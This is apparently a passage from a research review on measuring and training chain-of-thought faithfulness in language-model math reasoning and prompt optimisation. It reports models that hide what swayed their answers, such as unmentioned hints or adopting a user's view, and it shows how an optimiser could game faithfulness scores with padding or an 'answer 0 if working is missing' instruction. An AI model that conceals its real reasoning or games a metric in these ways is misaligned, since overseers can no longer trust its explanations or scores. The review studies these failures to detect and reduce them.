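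Developers can instead train for checkability directly. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) did this on school math by training one model to write solutions and a smaller one to check them. The first model was sometimes told to mislead the checker, which made the checker harder to fool. The solutions became easier to follow, but the model was less accurate than one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid that loss by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions so that they are easier to check. The rewritten solution must keep the solver's answer. A reader could confirm that the rewritten solution is valid without learning how the solver reached that answer.

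## Whether faithfulness can be made part of the score

A prompt optimiser keeps whatever raises its score, so one way to get more faithful reasoning might be to score faithfulness. Let $A(p)$ be the accuracy of prompt $p$ on the example problems, $F(p)$ a measure of faithfulness between 0 and 1, and $C(p)$ the average output in thousands of tokens. The optimiser would look for the prompt with the highest value of

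$$J(p)=A(p)+\lambda F(p)-\kappa C(p)$$

The weights set how much faithfulness and length count relative to accuracy. If λ is 0.5, a gain of 0.1 in faithfulness makes up for a loss of 5 points of accuracy. If κ is 0.2, an extra 100 tokens lowers the score as much as a loss of 2 points of accuracy. The table shows three invented prompts scored in three ways, with the winner in bold.

| What the prompt asks for | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Tokens | Accuracy only | Plus faithfulness (λ = 0.5) | Accuracy minus cost (κ = 0.2) |
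|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.84 | 0.20 | 300 | 0.84 | 0.94 | **0.78** |
| Short steps | 0.88 | 0.50 | 600 | 0.88 | **1.13** | 0.76 |
| Steps and checks | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1,500 | **0.90** | 1.10 | 0.60 |

Each prompt wins under one choice of weights, and the mathematics doesn't determine which weights are right. An optimiser could postpone the choice by comparing prompts on each measure separately, as GEPA does with individual problems. It would keep all three prompts, because each is best on one measure, and a person would then have to choose between them.

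None of the optimisers described so far includes faithfulness in its score, although some combine accuracy with other measures, such as cost or agreement across languages.

### Feedback on individual steps

GEPA's reflection model can read written comments from the scorer, and comments on particular steps would give it more information than a single number. To test the MathTales instruction to add a "Check" line after each operation, a program could change a sum in the model's solution from 40 to 42, let the model continue, and report whether the check caught the error. If the checks only repeated the 42, the reflection model might replace the instruction with one to check by subtraction. The optimiser would keep that rewrite if the new checks caught more planted errors.

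Some faithfulness tests are cheap enough to include in the score. Deleting each step and then showing each step alone takes two extra runs per step, or 14 for a seven-step solution. At seven steps per solution, a search with 445 scored runs, like the GEPA search on competition problems, would need about 6,200 extra runs. Basu and Chakraborty estimate that their test costs $1 to $2 per model for a task of up to 500 problems, so the expense would be small.

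Other tests are far slower. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues give timings for six measures on a single data-centre chip. Cutting the reasoning short and asking for an answer takes 0.043 seconds per problem, or about 19 seconds for 445 runs. Planting a mistake takes 3.88 seconds per problem, or about 29 minutes for the same number of runs. Making the model unlearn the knowledge behind each step takes 20 minutes per problem, or about 6 days in total. This last test also suits mathematics poorly, because unlearning a number or an operator can disrupt unrelated calculations.

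### What rewarding only correct answers does

Researchers have tried to make faithfulness part of the score more often in training than in prompt optimisation. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers uses the same kind of scorer as most prompt optimisers, so its effect on faithfulness is a useful comparison.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested 12 open models on 7,186 problems in seven subjects. They put a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue from there. A model counts as faithful on a problem if its output is consistent both with and without the flawed argument, and if the argument changed its reasoning or its answer. If the model changes position partway through, the output has to explain what was wrong.

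For the pencil problem, the planted text might be "24 + 16 = 48, so each child gets 6." A model that writes "each child gets 5" without mentioning the 48 fails the test. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction and suggest it is especially common in mathematics, where models were faithful on only 28% of problems, compared with 50% overall.

They also compared versions of two models at different stages of training:

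| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.33% | 65.87% |
| Fine-tuning on example solutions | 60.05% | 61.38% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.74% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.32% | 50.93% |

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. Without fine-tuning first, it made almost no difference, so rewarding only the answer does not always lower faithfulness. On the math problems, MiMo was faithful 7% of the time after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 34% after reinforcement learning alone, although the 7% figure covers far more of the problems.

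Part of the drop may be because models got better at catching errors. In Han and colleagues' test, a model fails if it spots the planted mistake at once and returns to its original answer, even if it explains the mistake, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Reinforcement learning may well make models better at recovering in this way. But incoherent output caused more failures than the planted mistake's lack of influence.

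These results seem to conflict with Basu and Chakraborty's claim that reinforcement learning produces faithful reasoning. The two studies probably tested some of the same models. The DeepSeek-R1 models with 32 and 70 billion parameters had step necessity above 91% on GSM8K, while models of those sizes in *RFEval* were faithful on 31% to 33% of math problems. If they are the same models, DeepSeek made them by training smaller models on R1's written solutions, without then applying reinforcement learning to them, so they are weaker evidence for or against the claim.

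The results conflict partly because the tests measure different things. Deleting a step tests whether the model needs it, while planting a bad argument tests whether the model deals with it openly. Yet a model that can work around a wrong sum should usually be able to replace a missing one, so its steps should score low on necessity. The token limit may also matter. Han and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens, enough to redo the whole problem. If the models in the deletion test had to answer with little further work, a missing calculation would hurt their answers more.

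Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used two other measures. For the first, they cut the reasoning off after each token and record the model's confidence in its eventual answer. If $p_k$ is the confidence after $k$ tokens and $p_T$ the confidence after all $T$, the causal importance of the reasoning is

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

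where JS is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A model that is already sure of its answer before it writes anything scores close to 0. The second measure is closer to checkability. A stronger model reads the reasoning with the stated answer removed, once with the question and once without, and the reasoning passes if it leads to the same answer both times.

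Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 reasoning tasks, some of them mathematical, and rewarded only correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and the second measure fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, so the written reasoning contributed little. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that rewarding only the answer in small models made unsupported steps worse in reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

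### Adding faithfulness to the reward

Yu and colleagues then added one of their measures to the reward, with the same weight as the correct answer (the extended objective with λ = 1 and no cost term). Both measures improved whichever one they rewarded, and accuracy stayed about the same as when only the answer was rewarded. On tasks the model could hardly do, the extra reward did not reliably help it find correct answers.

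The combination has not always worked so well:

- In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), equal rewards for correctness and faithfulness largely cancelled each other out. Faithfulness rose more slowly than when it was the only goal, and correctness stagnated.
- In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), which trained models that read images, a model earned credit only for a correct answer with consistent reasoning. Training collapsed onto shortcuts.

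These studies show that accuracy and faithfulness can conflict during optimisation, and that a designer cannot count on getting both by adding the two scores. Because the studies used different models, tasks and measures, they do not show which weight would be right for a math prompt.

Basu and Chakraborty tried their proposed reward for step necessity on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 200 GSM8K problems. The average reward was −0.14, compared with −0.34 for training on correctness alone. But the two methods use different rewards, so this comparison does not establish that the model came to depend more on its steps or solved more problems.

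The training method also affects faithfulness. Mohammadi, Kozak and Giachanou (2025) compared two methods in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. GRPO samples several replies to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, while DPO learns from pairs of better and worse replies. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO's faithfulness scores were 56% higher than DPO's on a test of logical entailment and 30% higher when a language model was the judge. GRPO was less stable with smaller models.

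Both of those scores depend only on the text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model that grades text cannot observe the computation behind it. Such a model could not tell the two identical pencil solutions apart.

Some methods named for faithfulness reward a different property. *FaithRL* (2026) rewards steps that the available evidence supports, which is closer to step correctness. After training on questions that require combining several facts, its models also did better on GSM8K and MATH-500. Average accuracy rose by 10.8 points and unsupported claims fell by 8.4 points. Supported steps help someone check a solution, whether or not those steps produced the answer.

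### Whether one measure improves the others

An optimiser needs a specific measure of faithfulness, so it matters whether improving one measure also improves the others. Sun and colleagues tested this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled several pieces of reasoning, scored them with one of six measures, and trained the model to prefer the best to the worst. They then scored the trained model's reasoning with all six.

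Four of the measures alter the reasoning text by cutting it short, planting a mistake, replacing it with filler or paraphrasing it. Training on one of these improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. Training on the planted-mistake measure lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Training on the unlearning measure generalised best, improving scores on the text-based measures in 47 of 55 comparisons. The gains were small, averaging 0.02 with DPO on measures that mostly run from −1 to 1.

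Sun and colleagues read the 27 pieces of reasoning with the largest gains on the text-based measures. In 15 of them, several measures had risen together, usually because the reasoning now supported the model's answer. In four of the 15, that answer was still wrong. For example, one question asked which wheel would stop a car fastest. Before training, the model argued for dry brake pads but chose wet ones. After training, it chose wet ones again and argued that water acts as a "bonding agent", and its score on the cutting-short measure rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The new argument fits the answer but is wrong, which leaves a reader worse off than before.

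In eight other cases, only the planted-mistake score had risen much. The model had mainly cut redundant text, reducing the average length from 899 characters to 730, and all eight answers stayed correct. In two more, the model had previously stated the decisive fact before going through the options, and it now went through the options first. Sun and colleagues interpret this as less after-the-fact rationalisation. It could also be just a change of order, because stating the decisive fact later raises this score even if the model settled on its answer just as early.

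### Training a model to admit what swayed it

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for reasoning that helps a second model predict what it will do. They add a cue, such as a professor's opinion, to a two-option question. The second model reads the first model's reasoning and predicts its answer to the same question without the cue. The reasoning passes if the prediction is right. If it fails, the first model rewrites it to state the cue's influence and then trains on the rewritten version.

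On a set of logical entailment questions, the share of cue-driven answers the second model detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The trained models could still follow the cues. In one example, a user who had eaten a spouse's doughnut thought it was no big deal. The trained model argued that eating it was wrong, but said it would adjust its answer to match the user's view, and did so.

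The benefits were narrow. On more general follow-up questions, the second model's predictions improved by only about 2 points, and in two of four datasets this was because the first model's answers had become more predictable, rather than its reasoning more informative. There was also little benefit for cues that argued against an option. Accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points.

Hase and Potts also tried to get the same result with prompts. They told a large Qwen model to reason exhaustively, to be faithful, or to write reasoning that would pass their test, which they described in the prompt. The last prompt worked fairly well, but training beat the best prompt by 25 points on a combined measure of detections and false alarms. They could not run the same comparison on gpt-oss-120b, because instructions hardly change how that model reasons. An optimiser that tried hundreds of prompts might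 do better than four hand-written ones, but it would have little room to improve the reasoning of a model like that.

### Whether shorter reasoning has to be less faithful

The cost term would be a problem if every cut in length made reasoning less faithful. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three reasoning models on competition math with rewards for brevity. They then tested the models on decisions such as whether a patient has diabetes. Other models predicted each decision with and without seeing the reasoning from a similar case. If $a_{\text{no}}$ and $a_{\text{cot}}$ are the accuracies of those predictions, the faithfulness score is

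$$\text{NSG}=\frac{a_{\text{cot}}-a_{\text{no}}}{1-a_{\text{no}}}$$

If the reasoning raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, for instance, it closes a quarter of the gap to perfect prediction and scores 25%.

The faithfulness score fell in 11 of 15 settings. With Olmo3-7B, one method shortened the reasoning by about 70% and lowered the score from 38.4% to around 21%. But another method shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%, so shorter reasoning is not always less faithful by this measure.

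Changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). Before training, Olmo answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for almost everyone else, and its reasoning cited glucose as the deciding factor. After training, in one setting, it also answered yes about a quarter of the time for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still emphasised glucose but no longer predicted its answers well.

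A prompt optimiser with a cost term could check for this by running each problem several times and seeing whether the answers agree. It is uncertain whether it would find the same pattern, since these models changed through training and nobody tested their faithfulness on math.

### How an optimiser could game the score

A faithfulness score is a proxy for faithfulness, so an optimiser can raise it without changing how the model reaches its answers. Suppose the score is Basu and Chakraborty's combination of necessity and sufficiency, and the deletion tests run under the optimised prompt. The instruction "If any working is missing, answer 0" could produce a nearly perfect score. Deleting any step would change the answer, and no single step would be enough to produce it, yet the model would solve problems exactly as before when no working was deleted.

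Padding can raise the causal importance score. If a model becomes sure of its answer halfway through a 20-token solution, half the tokens count towards the score. If it first spends 80 tokens restating the question, 90 of the 100 tokens count, and the score rises by 80% with no change in the reasoning. Yu and colleagues found that both of their measures tended to rise with length, although longer reasoning can also contain more real work. To guard against one form of gaming, they removed restatements of the question before applying their second measure, and the gains remained.

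*Why2Speak* (2026) reports that a reward for depending on the reasoning produced no measurable gain in faithfulness. This may be because, as the researchers argue, a model can earn such a reward by depending on the presence of some text in the reasoning space, whatever its content. Replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length would help to distinguish this from dependence on the content.

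Biddulph and Carroll's argument for readable prompts applies here, since anyone who read the prompt would see an instruction to answer 0 when working is missing. Keeping some faithfulness measures out of the search would also help, since a trick that works on one measure may fail on another.

### Using a proof checker as the scorer

A proof checker gives an optimiser a much more reliable score to work towards. If Lean checked each solution, a correct answer with an invalid step would earn nothing. The scorer would also have to reject proofs that contain `sorry`, the placeholder Lean allows for unfinished parts.

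The checker cannot verify that the formal statement matches the original question. If a problem calls for (24 + 16) ÷ 8 = 5, Lean will also accept 24 + 16 ÷ 8 = 26, because that equation is true too. Someone has to translate each problem correctly before the search begins, since benchmarks such as GSM8K supply only ordinary text and a final number.

A valid proof also need not be a useful explanation. A single command can make Lean do the pencil arithmetic without displaying any steps. Pandey and colleagues' optimised prompt for algebra asked only for Lean code, which works for checking a proof but not for explaining it to a student. An optimiser could add a request for an explanation to the prompt, but Lean would not check whether the explanation matched the proof, or whether the proof was related to how the model found its answer.

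## Why measures of faithfulness disagree, and a test that would settle a case

Researchers have no tool that can confirm faithfulness the way a proof checker can confirm that a solution is valid. Instead, they infer what the model relied on by making a change and seeing whether the answer or the explanation changes too. *CASE* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, sorts the measures by whether that change is to the question, the written reasoning or the model itself.

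| What researchers change | Example with the pencil problem | The reasoning passes if | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Add "A professor thinks the answer is 6" | The model switches to 6 and mentions the professor | Influences that nobody planted |
| The written reasoning | Delete "24 + 16 = 40", or replace all the working with dots | The answer changes | Steps the model used but can redo |
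| The model's stored knowledge | Make the model unlearn what a step relies on | The answer changes | Influences that the text never states |

These measures can disagree about a single solution because the hint test checks whether the working reports what caused the answer, while replacing the working with dots checks whether it was itself a cause. Suppose a model would normally answer 5. After reading that a professor favours 6, it writes "24 + 16 = 48, and 48 ÷ 8 = 6" and never mentions the professor, so the working fails the hint test. If the model goes back to 5 when we replace its working with dots but leave the professor's opinion in the question, it needed the false working to reach 6, and the working passes the dots test.

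### Whether faithful reasoning has to mention a hint

In December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava argued in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses two faults:

1. A model's computation is spread across the whole network, so any account of it in sentences has to leave things out.
2. An account can leave out one influence and still describe the others correctly.
3. The hint test counts every such omission as unfaithful.
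4. So the test cannot tell an unfaithful account from an incomplete one.

They then applied other measures to reasoning that had failed the hint test, using multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% for one of the larger models. In at least half of the cases they could test with a small Llama model, making the model unlearn one of the reasoning steps changed its answer.

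Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many replies to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 replies mentioned the hint was close to 90% for a Gemma model and below 50% for two Llama models. They take the rise in this chance with more replies as a sign that single replies are incomplete. But the chance can never fall as the number of replies grows. If every reply had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time, but a user who read only one reply would usually see no mention.

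Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can act. Let $p(x,c)$ be the model's probability of the hinted answer, given question $x$ and reasoning $c$. Write $x_h$ for the question with the hint and $c_h$ for the reasoning the model writes after seeing it. Then

$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

The indirect effect measures how much the reasoning produced with a hint changes the model's answer once the hint is removed. With the professor hint, this effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor.

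The text therefore affected the answer, but this does not make it a fair account of how the first model reached that answer. Reading "24 + 16 = 48, and 48 ÷ 8 = 6" would push a model towards 6 whether the first model wrote it to find the answer or to justify a 6 it had already adopted, so the indirect effect could be positive in both cases.

The results of the hint test also depend on how researchers detect a mention of the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. A search for set phrases found acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases, and adding a panel of language models raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, found acknowledgement in 69.7%. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree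 with people, the rates were 97.3% by the panel method and 53.9% by Sonnet. One Qwen model ranked first of 12 models by the panel method and seventh by Sonnet.

Simple word lists could be especially unreliable for mathematics. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counts the words "pattern" and "sequence" as mentions of a visual hint, so a solution about an arithmetic sequence would be counted as mentioning the hint regardless of what influenced it.

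The result also depends on which text researchers search. *Lie to Me* found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of hidden reasoning and about 28.6% of visible answers. An optimised prompt that shortens the visible solution could therefore lower the rate for visible answers without changing the hidden reasoning.

### When a measure points the wrong way

Zaman and Srivastava rely on other measures to defend reasoning that failed the hint test. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) give a reason to distrust at least one such measure. They used *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), which includes about 1,300 pieces of reasoning that experts labelled faithful or unfaithful. For two of the models, the benchmark also records how much the probability of the answer changes, on average, when one step is removed. This score is closely related to step necessity,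 so faithful reasoning should score higher.

| Expert label | Average step-removal score |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, faithful reasoning | 0.230 |
| Correct answer, reasoning written after the fact | 0.405 |
| Wrong answer, faithful reasoning | 0.371 |
| Wrong answer, unfaithful reasoning | 0.397 |

The score tended to rate unfaithful reasoning above faithful reasoning. When the researchers compared one piece of each, the faithful one scored higher only 35% of the time, whereas guessing would give 50%. Among correct answers, the figure was 33%.

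Their explanation is that a model that really solved a problem can solve it again with a step missing, which gives it a low necessity score. The score is high when the model wrote steps to fit an answer it could not find unaided, because it then cannot fill the gap. If so, a rise in necessity under an optimised prompt might only mean that the prompt made the model worse at the problem.

Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal on algebra questions. They took problems that two models had answered wrongly, suggested the right answer, and kept the solutions in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the suggestion. Genuine solutions scored higher than these only 39% of the time for one model and 25% for the other. But the genuine solutions came from problems the models had already solved without help, so we would expect the models to solve them again.

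The result counts against Zaman and Srivastava only by analogy, because they used dots and unlearning rather than step removal. *CASE* also cites an earlier study by the same two researchers in which replacing the text with filler and cutting it short were among the most reliable measures. But on logic questions in *FaithCoT-Bench*, cutting the text short agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict for two of the four models.

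The experts may also be wrong. They read the text without seeing the computation, and *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) warns that human judgements of faithfulness may be unsound for this reason. About 69% of the experts' "unfaithful" labels were given to wrong answers, so knowing that an answer was wrong may have influenced how they judged the reasoning.

To avoid human labels, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva built tasks in which the output shows which intermediate calculations must have taken place, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains. Angdembay and colleagues report that measures based on altering the input or reasoning also did worse than chance on these tasks. Zaman and Srivastava are therefore right that not mentioning a hint does not prove a model's reasoning unfaithful, but passing one of the other tests does not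 prove it faithful either.

### Solutions that end by stating the answer

Most math solutions end with a line such as "Answer: 5", and optimised prompts often require one. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found that this line can largely determine the results of tests that edit the reasoning.

Garcia gave the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5-3B worked solutions to GSM8K problems and asked for the final answer. Altering the last third of each solution cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, while altering the first or middle third did not reduce it. But when Garcia removed only the sentence that stated the answer, altering the last third cut accuracy from 96% to 92%. The large drop therefore depended on that sentence, and doesn't show that the important reasoning happens near the end.

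A second experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The answer line mattered far more than the reasoning. This was also true for competition problems. Altering the last third cut a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy from 69% to 6% when the boxed answer was present, and from 54% to 51% when it was not.

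Larger models copied the wrong answer less often. When the reasoning was correct but the last line was wrong, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer in all 200 cases in one version of the test and in 59% of cases in another. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so in 30% of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. Garcia tested no larger models, so the strongest current models may not have this problem.

A model that copies the last line of a finished solution may still have needed the steps to produce that solution. Garcia also stopped Qwen 2.5-7B at different points in its own solutions and asked for an answer. It was right 1.5% of the time with no steps, 14% after three steps and 49% after the whole solution. Because the model can copy the answer from a finished solution, a test on finished solutions can make the steps look unnecessary even though the model needed them to find the answer.

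This could distort a comparison between prompts. In the earlier example, the model that can do no arithmetic without writing it down and copies the last number in the text had a necessity of 50% on the short pencil solution. Under the MathTales prompt, it would write each calculation, repeat it as a check, and finish with "Answer: 5". The 5 would then appear three times, so no single deletion would change the answer, and necessity would fall to 0 even though the prompt had changed only the layout.

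Garcia recommends measuring accuracy on the question alone, recording where the answer appears, and altering the beginning, middle and end of the solution separately. When Garcia replaced the answer line with a sentence about verifying the computation, Phi-3-mini put the wrong sign on 58 of 100 answers, so it is safer to cut the solution off just before its final value first appears and have the model finish from there.

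### Four prompts on the same problems

The MathTales prompt suits a direct test because it asks for explicit steps and checks, and its model has no hidden reasoning. Artemis changed several prompts at once, so the test should use only the problem-solving prompt. Researchers would run four versions on GSM8K problems that were not used in the search.

| Prompt | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Seed | The original request for a simple step-by-step solution |
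| Optimised | The winning prompt, unchanged |
| Reduced | The winning prompt without its instructions to write out, split up and check calculations, but with its answer line |
| Length control | The reduced prompt plus a request to retell the story and describe its setting, adjusted until replies are as long as under the optimised prompt |

Comparing the optimised and reduced prompts shows what the explanation instructions do. The optimised prompt and the length control produce the same amount of text, so comparing them shows whether the kind of text matters.

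The control has to ask for neutral padding. An earlier study lengthened reasoning with self-verification and phrases such as "Read the question again", which Wang and Reid point out may help by themselves. It is also better for the model to write the padding than for researchers to insert it, because the model might never produce the inserted text itself. Wang and Reid tested this in a pilot with 335 long rewrites, and all 335 failed at the first token.

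Researchers would then measure six things:

- Accuracy, using a scorer that recognises equivalent answers.
- Completion, meaning the share of replies that reach a readable answer within a generous limit.
- Tokens, with input and output counted separately.
- Step correctness, marked by people who do not know which prompt produced the solution.
- Step necessity, measured on solutions cut off before the final value appears. Researchers would delete one calculation at a time, together with any line that merely repeats it.
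- Error detection, measured by planting one mistake in some solutions, leaving others correct, and asking readers to find any mistakes.

For the pencil problem, cutting the solution before the 5 leaves "24 + 16 = 40" and the check that repeats it. A model that can do one calculation without writing it down can still reach 5. If researchers delete both the sum and the check, the model has to do two calculations without writing them down, and it fails. The ordinary deletion test gives this model a necessity of 0, so the modified test detects a dependence that the ordinary one misses.

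Answers can also change by chance. When Angdembay and colleagues gave a Llama model a second attempt at problems it had answered wrongly, it solved 59% of them. Researchers should turn off random sampling where they can, rerun the solutions with nothing deleted, and subtract the rate at which those answers change.

Accuracy will differ between the prompts, and the model may reason differently when it gets an answer right than when it gets one wrong, so the necessity comparison should use only problems that the model solves under all four prompts. Researchers should also interleave the prompts instead of running them one after another, because server trouble affected one of the Qwen comparisons by Giummarra and colleagues.

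### What each view predicts

| Comparison | Transparency view | Added-text view | Scorer view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity: optimised against length control | Clearly higher | About the same | No firm prediction |
| Accuracy: optimised against reduced | Higher, because the steps do some of the work | Higher or the same | Higher only if explanation helps the score |
| Error detection: optimised against length control | Higher | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |
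| Gain over the seed | Mostly better solutions | No firm prediction | Whatever the scorer counts, including completion and format |

The strongest evidence for the transparency view would be a rise in necessity that disappears when researchers remove the explanation instructions. The rise would count only if accuracy without written steps stayed the same. If that accuracy fell, the prompt may only have made the model worse at solving problems without those steps, the failure Angdembay and colleagues describe.

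If necessity were the same under the optimised prompt and the length control, the added-text view would have good support for this prompt and model. If readers still found more errors under the optimised prompt, its solutions would be easier to check, but there would be no evidence that they were more faithful.

The scorer view would gain support if the reduced prompt kept the whole improvement over the seed, mainly through higher completion. But if accuracy fell, a defender could say that explanation had helped the score, so this test alone cannot refute the view. Refuting it requires a second search with the same model, seed and problems, in which the scorer subtracts points for output length. The scorer view predicts that the new winning prompt will call for less explanation, unless shorter output would lose more points through lower accuracy than it gained through the smaller length penalty.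 If several such searches kept producing long explanations that did not help accuracy, the results would count against the view.

Necessity covers only one aspect of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* recommends using the existing measures together. A useful addition would be to plant a wrong answer in some of the questions and record how often the model adopts it and its output discloses this, using at least two methods to detect the disclosure.

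### How many problems the test needs

Suppose necessity is 15% under the length control and 25% under the optimised prompt. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, researchers need the following number of independent steps per prompt:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.15(0.85)+0.25(0.75)\big]}{(0.25-0.15)^2}\approx 247$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The bracketed term measures how much results vary from step to step.

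Steps from the same solution are not independent, because some problems are easier than others to redo from any point. With $m$ steps per problem and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number of steps grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. For five steps and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, which gives about 544 steps, or 109 problems.

Using the same problems for every prompt reduces the number needed, because a problem that is easy to redo under one prompt is probably easy under another. If necessity under the two prompts has a correlation of 0.3 across problems, fewer than 80 problems are enough. Comparing the optimised prompt with each of the other three requires more problems. Dividing the 5% significance level by three, to allow for the extra chances of a false positive, raises the requirement from 109 problems to about 145. With five deletions per problem and four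 prompts, 145 problems require 2,900 short runs.

Detecting a smaller rise, from 15% to 20%, would take about 400 problems under the original assumptions. Detecting the 1.3-point rise that Basu and Chakraborty saw when they asked a model to justify its steps would take more than 5,000, and GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems. A null result on 109 problems would therefore rule out a large effect of the prompt but not a small one.

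Accuracy and error detection need their own sample-size calculations. If 15% of problems change between right and wrong when the prompt changes, detecting a net accuracy difference of 5 percentage points takes about 470 problems. If readers find 70% of planted errors with one prompt and 85% with another, detecting that difference takes about 118 readings per prompt. For example, 118 people could each read one faulty solution from each of the four prompts, each on a different problem. They would also need to read some correct solutions so that researchers could count false alarms.

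### Luck in choosing the prompt

The test needs held-out problems because part of an optimiser's apparent gain is luck. For the best of $k$ prompts tried on $n$ problems, the rule of thumb from Giummarra and colleagues puts that part at roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

The 8.3 points for SkillOpt's run on MATH-500 come from $n=50$, $k=20$ and a spread in score differences of $\sigma=0.24$. These values make the first factor 3.4 points, the typical error in one prompt's average gain. The second factor is 2.45, which allows for picking the prompt that gained most by chance out of 20.

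The formula tends to overestimate the gain when there are few candidates. The best of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which would give a gain of 6.3 points. Giummarra and colleagues also simulated searches in which no prompt was better than the seed, and the median apparent gain was 6.2 points. SkillOpt's actual gain of 6 points was therefore about what luck alone would produce. GEPA compared only three candidates on 100 problems, and its validation score rose by 6 points, a larger gain than in 95% of the simulated searches.

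The effect shrinks slowly with more problems and grows slowly with more candidates. In the SkillOpt example, using 200 problems instead of 50 would halve the effect from 8.3 points to about 4.2. Trying 100 candidates instead of 20, still with 50 problems, would raise it from 8.3 points to 10.3.

Held-out problems give a fair estimate of the winning prompt's accuracy, but they don't remove the effect of luck on its wording. If several candidates were about equally good, the one that asked for checks may have won by chance, so its instruction to check is weak evidence of what the optimiser tends to favour. The four-prompt test would settle what the instructions in one MathTales prompt do. To learn what Artemis usually does, researchers would have to repeat the search several times from the same seed, test each winner, and treat each search as a single observation.
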